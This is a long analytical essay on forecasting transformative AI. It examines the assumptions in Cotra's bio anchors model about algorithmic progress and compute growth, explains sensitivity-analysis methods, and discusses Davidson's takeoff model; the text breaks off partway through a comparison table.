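For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation it took to train each one to the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. With a shorter training schedule for AlexNet, the total gain would have been 30x rather than 44x, which is still a halving about every 17 months.

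Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, because she expected a general ability to improve more slowly than a score on a narrow test. She also capped the total improvement from algorithms by 2100. She gave the lifetime anchor a halving time of 3.5 years and a cap of 2 OOM, the short-horizon anchor 3 years and 2 OOM, and the genome anchor 3 years and 3 OOM. The other three anchors had halving times of 2 years, with caps of 3 OOM for the medium horizon, 4 for the long horizon and 5 for evolution. She varied the caps because she thought researchers would have less compute left to save if TAI already needed little.

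For language models, the measured rate has been much higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate is that a model could match earlier results with half the computation after 8.4 months, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. The central estimate is close to 3x, or 0.48 OOM, a year. At 3x a year, progress reaches a cap of 2 OOM in about four years and a cap of 3 OOM in about six. If the rate has held since 2020, algorithmic progress has already reached the caps on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and nearly reached those on the genome and medium-horizon anchors, although the forecasting model runs to 2100.

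In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander compares Cotra's assumption of about 30% algorithmic progress a year with an observed 200%. He considers this her decisive mistake and thinks correcting it alone would have brought her forecast date very close to current opinion. That is true only if the correction also removes the caps.

The medium-horizon anchor shows why. On Cotra's original inputs, $100 billion buys about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2040. By then, halving every two years has cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP and reached the 3-OOM cap. The compute is still too small by a factor of about 12. From that point only cheaper hardware and 3% growth in spending close the gap, at about 1.36x a year, which takes until 2048. If algorithms improve 3x a year but the cap stays, the requirement reaches 3 × 10^31 in 2026 instead of 2040. It then stops falling, and the date is still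 2048. Without the cap the date is 2032. (Cotra has the requirement reach its floor only by 2100, so in her full model the faster rate would gain some years even with the cap in place.)

The halving time at least came from data, although she adjusted it. The caps were guesses about how much improvement was possible, and the caps matter more than the halving time when algorithms improve quickly.

### The same anchors at two growth rates

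A simpler calculation shows how the growth rate and the anchors interact. It starts from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, a more exact figure for GPT-3 than 10^23, and assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate with no caps. A rate of 2.5x a year (0.4 OOM) is close to what Cotra's inputs imply for 2025 to 2040. A rate of 12x a year (1.08 OOM) is close to many estimates of growth since 2020. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, gives 10x as a conservative figure.

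| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Wait at 2.5x a year | Wait at 12x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 11 years (2031) | 4 years (2024) |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 19 years (2039) | 7 years (2027) |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 25 years (2045) | 9 years (2029) |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 28 years (2048) | 10 years (2030) |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 36 years (2056) | 13 years (2033) |
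| Evolution | 10^41 | 44 years (2064) | 16 years (2036) |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 OOM apart, a difference of 33 years if effective compute grows 2.5x a year and 12 years if it grows 12x. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by two and a half years at 2.5x but by only eleven months at 12x. The growth rate therefore also affects how much the choice of anchor matters, and someone who expects 12x a year has little reason to dispute the details of the evolution anchor. Even the evolution anchor gives an earlier date at 12x than the short-horizon anchor does at 2.5x.

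The table leaves out the changes in Cotra's growth rate. Her inputs imply growth of roughly 6x a year from GPT-3 to 2025, then about 2.6x a year until 2040, and less after that. The table also uses only the median of each anchor, and it omits both her caps and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development.

One row can already be compared with events. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, twelve times the median of the lifetime anchor. AI had not changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution by late 2026, so in that case the lifetime anchor was probably too low. But if algorithms have improved only 1.6x a year, as one recent experiment suggests, the same run was equivalent to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is below that median.

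Critics of the forecasts disagree about how far growth exceeded expectations. Alexander compares an expected 3.6x a year with an observed 10.7x. John Crox, who re-ran Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with newer data, put the figures at about 2.5x and 12x. The expected figures differ mostly because Crox multiplied only the model's starting growth rates for spending and software, while Alexander also included the slower improvement in hardware. Alexander's expected figure is 1.44 times Crox's, which is about what a year of cheaper hardware adds.

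The observed figures are closer, since both men used 3x for algorithms. Alexander multiplied this by 3.6x for physical compute, and Crox by 4x or more. Alexander's account also contains a separate figure of 3.6x, for the growth in effective compute that forecasters expected. Epoch AI's current figure of 5x for physical compute would raise the total to 15x. These differences hardly affect the dates. The medium-horizon anchor takes 10.7 years to reach at 10.7x a year and 9.4 years at 15x. Uncertainty about the growth rate of algorithms affects the dates much more.

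### How fast do algorithms improve?

Several methods put algorithmic progress at roughly 3x a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition halves about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from under four months to over two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4x in 2025 and that a study of open-model prices found 3x. Price-based estimates need care because prices also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins and extra training that developers do to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, but uses 3.2x after adjusting for hardware and looking only at open models.

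Studies of newer models give higher and less certain estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts many AI tests on a common scale. Its main method gives 6x a year, and a direct comparison of models gives a central estimate of 10x, with individual estimates between 2x and 400x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute, which gave 16x to 60x a year.

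The slope of such a line depends heavily on where it starts. If the first model to reach a given level used compute inefficiently, any ordinary successor makes progress look fast. Commenters on Scher's post objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving his result. He answered that he also found steep slopes at levels where neither model appears, and that he preferred the median, which outliers affect less. Ho gives an extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, a fivefold monthly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

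Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. He said he might give a different number on another day. His guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Most earlier estimates leave out post-training or capture only part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2x to 6x, citing a study from 2024.

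Some of the disagreement is about what to count as an algorithm. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. In an early example that Ho cites, a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. Most estimates leave out the compute used to train the large model. Because that model has to be trained first, distillation is little help to a developer who wants to build the most capable model in the world, which is the case a forecast of TAI has to cover. Better training data may also explain much of the measured progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6x a year in experiments that hold the data and model size fixed, close to Hernandez and Brown's rate for image recognition.

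Alexander attributes Cotra's error to her choice of an easy task. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the savings available at AlexNet's level of accuracy, and progress at the frontier was faster. This explanation fits the finding that gains depend on the amount of compute.

The main evidence that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage grows because Transformers get more out of each increase in compute. A later version of the paper extends the trend to the largest models of 2023 and estimates a total gain of 6,930x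 since 2012, about 2.2x a year. But for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only 20x, less than the gain from hardware.

Two innovations account for most of this gain. At 2023 scale, 72% of it (measured in orders of magnitude) comes from the switch to Transformers. Most of the rest comes from "Chinchilla rebalancing", DeepMind's discovery in 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more data. Most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small savings that did not grow with compute.

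These results are a problem for compute-based forecasts because the standard calculation adds up the growth of spending, hardware and algorithms as if each were independent. If algorithmic gains grow with scale, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in physical compute and would slow with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies the same weakness in models of AI that speeds up its own development, and recommends measuring efficiency at several scales to resolve it.

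The base year also complicates the comparison with 3x. GPT-3 was a Transformer, so a requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms already includes the gain from switching to Transformers. If that gain is 72% of the total, all the other innovations are worth only about 12x, and Cotra's slow rate looks less mistaken as an estimate of progress in network design than the comparison suggests. The high estimates for 2023 to 2025 are still evidence against her rate, because they also count gains from data and post-training, and her "algorithmic progress" was meant to cover anything that lowers the requirement.

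The evidence on scale is thin. Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^17 FLOP to train any LSTM and at most 10^18 to train any model, so they had to extrapolate to 10^23. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's advantage at 10x to 50x at large scale, far below the several hundred times that the extrapolation implies. Ho also points out that AI improved a great deal during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

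On this evidence, a forecaster could defend any rate of algorithmic progress from about 1.6x to 10x a year. If physical compute also grows 4x a year, effective compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor about 14 years after 2020 at the low end and 7 years after at the high end. Both are much shorter than the 28 years at Cotra's rate, so her rate was clearly too low, though nobody knows by how much.

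### The case for slower compute growth

The table's fast rate also assumes that developers can keep expanding their training runs at the current pace. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, argues that spending can't keep growing fast enough. Physical compute has been growing about 3.55x a year, mostly because developers spend more, and the post projects that the largest training system will cost $140 billion in 2028. Two more years at the same pace would raise the cost to $770 billion, which the author thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once spending stops growing, compute would grow only 1.4x a year, as hardware gets cheaper. The compute of training systems would grow about 2,000x between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000x would take another 22 years.

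Longer training runs will also stop contributing to growth. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this length around 2027. A much longer run would finish on outdated chips with outdated methods. If run length stops growing and nothing replaces it, growth of 5x a year falls to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

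The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The largest training runs are growing twice as fast, so adding more chips means taking a larger share of the world's supply. This can continue for a while because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, the leading developers still use a minority of the total, and their growing revenue lets them buy more of it. But within a few years they may hold so much that their growth depends on total production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and speeding up production further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

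Construction plans point to continued growth over the next few years. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one with the power of 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI projects on its dashboard that current trends will last until 2030. The argument for a slowdown is strongest for the 2030s, and it depends on AI not earning enough to pay for further expansion. It therefore has little force if AI becomes extremely valuable before the money runs out, which is the scenario that forecasters of early TAI have in mind.

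A slowdown would delay the later dates more than the earlier ones. Suppose effective compute grows 12x a year until 2028, after which physical compute grows 1.4x a year and algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3x a year. The medium-horizon date moves from 2030 to 2032, and the evolution date from 2036 to 2042. If algorithmic gains depend on scale and also slow, to 1.6x a year, the dates become 2035 and 2053. They are then 18 years apart instead of six, so the choice of anchor matters again.

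## What sensitivity analysis can and cannot show

Whether the anchor or the growth rate matters more for the date depends partly on how uncertain each one is. Modellers investigate this with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or structure change. Cotra's 2020 report included one, but Alexander suggests in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post that a more formal analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. It probably could have, but only if the analyst had allowed for progress far faster than Cotra assumed.

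### Three kinds of analysis

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis. An uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a prediction is, for example by running the model many times with different plausible inputs. A sensitivity analysis then identifies which inputs cause that uncertainty. Many modellers confuse the two, and economists often call an uncertainty analysis a sensitivity analysis.

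In a one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller sets every input to its best guess, moves one input to its lowest and highest plausible values, records how the output changes, and resets that input before moving the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, an earlier paper by Saltelli and Paola Annoni, describes this as the most popular method in the literature. It is easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the input that moved. It also stays close to the best guesses, which modellers tend to trust, and is less likely to crash the model than changing many inputs together.

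A scenario-based analysis changes several inputs at once, usually to values that are all optimistic or all pessimistic. It shows how far the output can move, but not which input moved it. The scenarios usually have no probabilities attached.

In a global analysis, every input varies over its whole range at the same time. The most common version is variance-based. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model on thousands of random combinations, and divides the variance of the results among the inputs. An input's share is its first-order index:

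S_i = V(E[y | x_i]) / V(y)

Here y is the output, V(y) is its variance, and E[y | x_i] is the average output when input x_i is fixed and the others vary. The index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the true value of x_i were known. An index of 0.7 for the growth rate means that learning the growth rate would remove, on average, 70% of the variance in the date. When the inputs are independent and their effects add up, the indices sum to 1. If they sum to less than 1, the rest of the variance comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

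One-at-a-time analysis can't detect interactions between inputs, and Saltelli and colleagues explain why geometrically. Suppose a model has three inputs, so that every combination of values is a point in a cube, with the best guesses at the centre. Moving one input at a time leads from the centre to the middle of each face but never to a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the volume, so the analysis leaves nearly all the possible combinations unexplored.

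Varying one input at a time does no harm if the model is linear, because the modeller can add the separate effects to find the result when several inputs take extreme values together. A compute-based forecast is not linear, since it divides the gap in compute by the growth rate.

### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Suppose the gap between present effective compute and the training requirement is 11 orders of magnitude (OOM) and effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM per year. The wait is 27.5 years. If the requirement is 4 OOM higher, the wait is 10 years longer. If growth is 0.25 OOM per year, the wait is 16.5 years longer. Adding both effects to the original wait gives 54 years, but if both changes happen together, the wait is 15 / 0.25 = 60 years. The extra six years arise because each of the four additional OOM also takes longer at the slower growth rate.

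Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress produce a much larger interaction. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, where algorithms could cut the requirement by at most 3 OOM, the dates are:

| Algorithmic progress | Cap of 3 OOM | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2 years | 2048 | 2044 |
| Requirement falls 3x a year | 2048 | 2032 |

With Cotra's other inputs held fixed, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress has no effect on the forecast date, and changing only the cap brings it forward by four years. Changing both brings it forward by 16 years, so testing them separately understates the importance of algorithmic progress.

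A published test had a similar result. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the growth forecasts from their 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. The forecasters expected algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years. That forecast was about image recognition, so Hadshar also tried a slower halving time of 2.7 years. The output did not change significantly, likely because the caps limit how much a faster rate can reduce the requirement. A reader of this test could reasonably have concluded that algorithmic progress needed no further study, but three years later Alexander named it as the decisive error.

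### How much each input adds to the uncertainty

For the basic equation, we can use a little calculus to divide the uncertainty between the requirement and the growth rate. If G is the gap in OOM and g is the growth rate in OOM per year, the wait is G / g years.

An error of ΔG in the gap changes the wait by ΔG/g years. A small error of Δg in the growth rate changes it by about −G·Δg/g² years, because −G/g² is the derivative of G/g with respect to g. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

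variance of the wait ≈ (s_R / g)² + (G·s_g / g²)²

Here s_R is the standard deviation of the training requirement in OOM, and s_g is the standard deviation of the growth rate. Since forecasters know present compute fairly well, s_R is also the standard deviation of the gap.

Growth contributes more than the requirement when G·s_g/g > s_R. Dividing both sides by G gives s_g/g > s_R/G, so the input with the larger percentage uncertainty contributes more.

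Suppose the gap is 11 OOM with a standard deviation of 4, and the growth rate is 0.4 OOM per year with a standard deviation of 0.15. Uncertainty in the gap contributes 4 / 0.4 = 10 years, and uncertainty in the growth rate contributes 11 × 0.15 / 0.16 = 10.3 years. The standard deviation of the date is the square root of 10² + 10.3², or about 14 years. If the forecaster uses a point estimate for growth, the second term vanishes and the standard deviation falls to 10 years. This removes more than half of the variance without any new evidence about growth.

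The approximation is rough when the uncertainties are this wide. It treats early and late errors as equally large, so a change of two standard deviations in growth moves the date by 21 years in either direction. But growth of 0.7 OOM per year shortens the wait from 27.5 years to 16, while growth of 0.1 lengthens it to 110. A normal distribution for g also gives some probability to growth near zero, which makes the true variance of the date infinite.

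Taking logarithms avoids this problem because the log of the wait is the log of G minus the log of g, so the two errors add exactly. If G and g have lognormal distributions with about the same percentage uncertainties as before, the wait has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 16 and 46 years. Fixing growth at the point estimate of 0.4 narrows this range to 19 to 40 years, which removes early dates as well as late ones.

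The uncertainty of the growth rate also depends on whether spending, hardware and algorithms move together. If each has a standard deviation of 0.087, the total has a standard deviation of 0.15 when they are independent and 0.26 when they all rise and fall together. This raises the standard deviation of the date from 14 years to about 20.

There are reasons to expect a forecast's inputs to move together. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains from algorithms may depend on the amount of physical compute. Hardware progress may also depend on spending. In a discussion of Cotra's report, a commenter from the chip industry noted that the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes roughly 25 years to double. Chips can keep getting cheaper at the same pace only if factories take a growing share of the economy.

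### The 2020 report's own ranges

Cotra's sensitivity analysis was based on scenarios. Besides her best guess, she gave a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast, with inputs at the edges of what she found plausible. For example, her conservative input for the most expensive training run of 2025 was $300 million instead of $1 billion. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique of one of Karnofsky's posts, collects the results:

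| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The conservative median is 40 years later than the best guess, while the aggressive median is 10 years earlier. The basic equation is asymmetric in the same direction, since halving the growth rate adds twice as many years as doubling it removes.

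Cotra never said how likely the true median was to fall between 2040 and 2090, so, as a commenter on the critique pointed out, that range isn't a confidence interval. Only two years later, she moved her own median to 2040, the edge of what she had considered plausible.

Karnofsky found the scenarios somewhat reassuring because nearly all of them gave a high probability of TAI this century. He also thought computing would probably become plentiful enough this century to reach even the highest anchors, and that this conclusion depended on fewer assumptions than the exact dates did. Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that this result came mainly from Cotra's assumption about falling hardware prices, and that under her own conservative inputs nobody comes close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100. Agreement between scenarios means little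 if they all share an assumption that might be wrong.

Cotra also told Filan that she had tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then weighting the three neural network anchors equally and leaving out the rest. The median and the probability of TAI within 30 years stayed about the same. But when Filan asked about the early part of the distribution, she agreed that weighting all six equally gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years.

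Cotra's report was meant mainly to help Open Philanthropy decide whether to plan for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, and Cotra said the foundation was more interested in the early tail of the forecast than the late one. The inputs that most affect the median may not be the ones that most affect the early tail, so a sensitivity analysis has to examine the output that the decision depends on.

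### Growth rates without a range

Barnett's main objection was that Cotra used point estimates for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The final forecast therefore included her uncertainty about the compute requirement, which spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but none about these three inputs. Cotra had warned in the report that the three estimates were much more tentative than her distribution for the requirement, and she provided a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own.

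Barnett expected correcting this to widen the forecast, and his doubts about hardware would also make it later. Before 2020 he had thought AGI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he saw little reason in the report to narrow that range. A commenter accepted his point about uncertainty but made an observation that was more useful in hindsight: adding uncertainty to a distribution thickens both tails, so it should also raise the probability of AGI by 2030.

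In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn considered the bio anchors model overconfident because it used single values for the halving times of hardware prices and of the compute requirement. He would have preferred distributions that change over time, but he didn't build them. Instead he changed the point estimates and got a median forecast of 2036, or 2032 in a more aggressive version. In a third version, with a median of 2041, he widened the spread by hand to account for what the model left out.

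Alexander rightly credits Hobbhahn with expecting faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this explains only part of the 16 years between their medians. Hobbhahn's best guess was that the compute requirement halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, an efficiency gain of about 1.6x a year. That is roughly half the rate that later studies measured for language models. He also assumed slightly slower hardware progress than Cotra, a view he later withdrew. In the basic equation, these two changes to the growth rates bring the date forward by about three years.

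Hobbhahn's estimate of how fast the model would have to run had a larger effect. Cotra had assumed ten times the computing speed of a human brain, and Hobbhahn assumed about a third of the brain's speed. Each order of magnitude of speed changes the neural network anchors by nearly two orders of magnitude, so his estimate lowers the compute requirement by about 2.7 orders of magnitude and brings the date forward by about seven years. The remaining years come from his other changes and from parts of the full model that the basic equation leaves out. His forecast ended up near today's medians mostly because he lowered the requirement, but this is hard to see from his results since he changed the inputs together.

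Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* describes a combination of AGI forecasts with a median of 2030 and a 90% chance of AGI by 2045, while Cotra's model put the chance of TAI by 2045 below 50%. Alexander is making this comparison when he says that her analysis gave less than 10% to dates as early as the current median.

The comparison is not exact, since she forecast when the compute for TAI would be affordable, and the other forecasts are about AGI. It also doesn't prove her wrong, because today's medians are forecasts too, and events with an 8% probability do sometimes happen. But the growth inputs were wrong whatever happens in 2030, and the probabilities did not allow for that error.

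### The argument about Moore's law

The best-known sensitivity test of Cotra's model came from Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who argued that the model's forecast depended almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more transistors, which has made computation steadily cheaper. Cotra assumed that hardware would improve by several more orders of magnitude before levelling off. Nostalgebraist lowered that ceiling, kept the other inputs the same, and checked the resulting probability of TAI by 2100.

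With Cotra's ceiling, the probability was 78%. If hardware improved only 144-fold through conventional methods and another sixfold in other ways, it was 52%. If hardware did not improve after 2020, it was still 34%.

The engineer and blogger Dan Luu cited these numbers in an essay on the methods of futurists, but he misread 34%, the last one, as the result for a 144-fold improvement. On that reading, a further sixfold improvement added 18 percentage points, while the next 10,000-fold added only 26. Luu concluded that the model produced nonsense, and that anyone who used it to arrive at 80% had in effect picked a random number.

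Paul Christiano, who disclosed that Cotra is his wife, traced the mistake. Going from no improvement to 144 × 6 is a change of about three orders of magnitude and adds 18 points. Going from there to Cotra's ceiling is a change of about four orders of magnitude and adds 26 points. Both work out to about six points per order of magnitude. Luu corrected his essay.

Christiano explained that the model spreads its probability over roughly 20 orders of magnitude, so each one gets about 5%, or a couple of percentage points per year at the growth rates Cotra assumed. He also disputed that hardware was the most important input. He argued that it took a change of seven orders of magnitude in the hardware ceiling to move the probability from 34% to 78%, and that physics and ordinary extrapolation limit the plausible values to a narrower range. He added that the ceiling made little difference to the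 forecast for the next 10 or 20 years, because hardware would not reach it by then.

Christiano was right about both the arithmetic and the ceiling. Alexander adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the ceiling probably won't matter. But Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing what Alexander considers the real weakness, which is that the 34% depended on a separate forecast of algorithmic progress that Cotra had hardly researched.

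Christiano's rule of thumb can also be used to test that input. Effective compute grows by about 6 OOM between 2020 and 2030 on Cotra's inputs, but by nearly 11 at 12x a year. Without her caps, the extra 5 OOM would add about 25 percentage points to her 8% for 2030, bringing it to about a third. The full model would give a figure closer to one half, because the distribution is denser in the middle than at the edges. Faster growth therefore raises the early forecast substantially, whereas Nostalgebraist's test of the ceiling barely changed it.

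### Ranges and structure

Distributions would have exposed the problem, as Alexander suggests, only if they had been wide enough. In the worked example, growth had a mean of 0.4 OOM per year and a standard deviation of 0.15. Growth of 12x a year is 1.08 OOM, four and a half standard deviations above that mean. To bring it within two standard deviations, the forecaster would have needed a standard deviation of 0.34, almost as large as the mean itself. A global analysis with the narrower distribution would have correctly identified growth as an important source of uncertainty, but would still have given almost no probability to the growth that occurred.

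In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests, gave 5th and 95th percentiles as well as medians for the growth inputs. Hadshar and the institute replaced Cotra's growth inputs with these forecasts and left her distribution for the requirement unchanged. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years.

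With all the growth inputs at their most aggressive values the median was about 2065, and with all of them at their most conservative it was after 2100. Hadshar treats this as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval. A true 90% interval would be narrower, since independent inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Yet even this wide range lies entirely after Cotra's date, and most of the evidence since then has pointed to earlier dates. By 2023, the measured price of computation was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. (They did not believe in the model anyway. With their inputs it gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, while the median superforecaster gave less than 4%.)

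Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers sometimes narrow their input ranges because an honest analysis would give an inconveniently wide result. For models that inform policy, they recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges. Inflating one range can be as misleading as shrinking another. In the worked example, raising the standard deviation of the requirement from 4 to 6 OOM cuts growth's share of the variance from 52% to 32%, although growth is no better understood than before. Cotra's distribution for the requirement was about that wide, so almost any uncertainty about growth would have looked modest next to it.

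The structure of the model can matter as much as the ranges. David Roodman's review, announced in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, proposed multiplying the anchors' distributions instead of averaging them. In the earlier example with two anchors, averaging gave a standard deviation of about 4 OOM and multiplying gave about 1.4. At 1.4 OOM, the requirement contributes only 3.5 years to the uncertainty of the date, and growth accounts for about 90% of the variance instead of about half. There are good reasons to prefer averaging, but the choice of method determines which input looks important, and an analyst who varies only the inputs won't see that effect.

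Other structural choices are harder to test because they are omissions. Cotra's model has no term for AI that speeds up AI research, so varying its inputs cannot show how much that would matter. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that TAI could easily take much more or much less time than the model implied "for reasons that are essentially not modeled in Bio Anchors at all". For example, training data for some crucial tasks might be extremely hard to get, or a breakthrough might let AI learn without so much trial and error.

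Filan asked Cotra how large such outside errors were compared with the uncertainty inside the model. She thought they were considerable but smaller, because the compute requirement alone spanned 22 orders of magnitude. That comparison leaves out errors in the inputs she had fixed. If effective compute grows 12x a year from 2020 to 2030, it will gain about 5 orders of magnitude more than her inputs implied, which is nearly a quarter of that range.

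## Tests on later models, from takeoff speeds to AI 2027

Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Cotra's, built a model that includes AI speeding up AI research, which hers left out. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated the length of the takeoff, which he defined as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. His model also gives a date for full automation, and John Crox's 2025 re-run with newer inputs shows how much that date depends on each of the compute requirement and the growth rate.

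### Davidson's requirement, gap and feedback loop

Davidson based his training requirement mostly on Cotra's anchors. He defined AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is a more demanding target than Cotra's TAI. He assumed that AGI would take ten times as much compute to train, which put his median at about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

His second input is the effective FLOP gap, the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was 4 OOM, which meant that AI trained with 10^32 FLOP could do 20% of tasks, but he thought anything from 1 to 8 OOM was plausible. He estimated that the AI of the time could automate less than 1% of tasks, so he had only indirect evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more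 improvements of that size would cross the gap, which suggests about 5 OOM. Differences in brain size and IQ among people suggest about 2 OOM, though Davidson called this extrapolation "heroic".

A reviewer objected to this reasoning in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap is between the paid tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest, so evidence about a single skill, such as the range of human ability at Go, is barely relevant. The reviewer also pointed out that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds, and that Davidson had roughly averaged them even though the highest lower bound is the most informative. The objection seems right, and it suggests a gap larger than 4 OOM.

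At each step, the model converts the effective compute of the largest training run into a share of tasks that AI can do. If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further because AI can do far more work on its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. Davidson guesses that the total multiplier is at most 1/(1 − x)^3, so automating half of the tasks makes research two to eight times as productive. This research improves algorithms and chips, which increases effective compute and lets AI do more tasks at the next step.

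In the model, investors also "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it can do about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest training run then grows about threefold a year until it reaches a limit.

With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the 4-OOM gap takes about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years with it. He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10% chance before 2030 and at least a 10% chance of 2100 or later. He put the comparable median from Cotra's model at 2053.

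Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, and the median date moved to about 2034. Changing the requirement by five OOM therefore moved the date by about ten years. For algorithmic progress he kept a rate close to Cotra's, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. He called this conservative and reported that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. A reader in 2023 would have concluded that the compute requirement mattered more than the rate of algorithmic progress.

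In a separate analysis, Davidson varied one input at a time and ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of the takeoff. The requirement ranked first and the gap second. Because this method misses interactions between inputs, the reviewer proposed averaging each input's effect over the plausible values of the others. This matters for the gap, for example, because widening it while the requirement stays fixed makes the takeoff longer but brings AGI forward. AI reaches 20% automation with less compute, so it starts speeding up research sooner.

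### Crox's two corrections

Crox changed Davidson's model by raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to 12x a year, using Epoch AI's measurements, and lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He reported a date for each change separately, so the results form a small two-factor test. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the same changes to the basic equation, starting from Crox's estimate that the leading models of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

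| Inputs | Davidson's model | Basic equation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 | 2047 |
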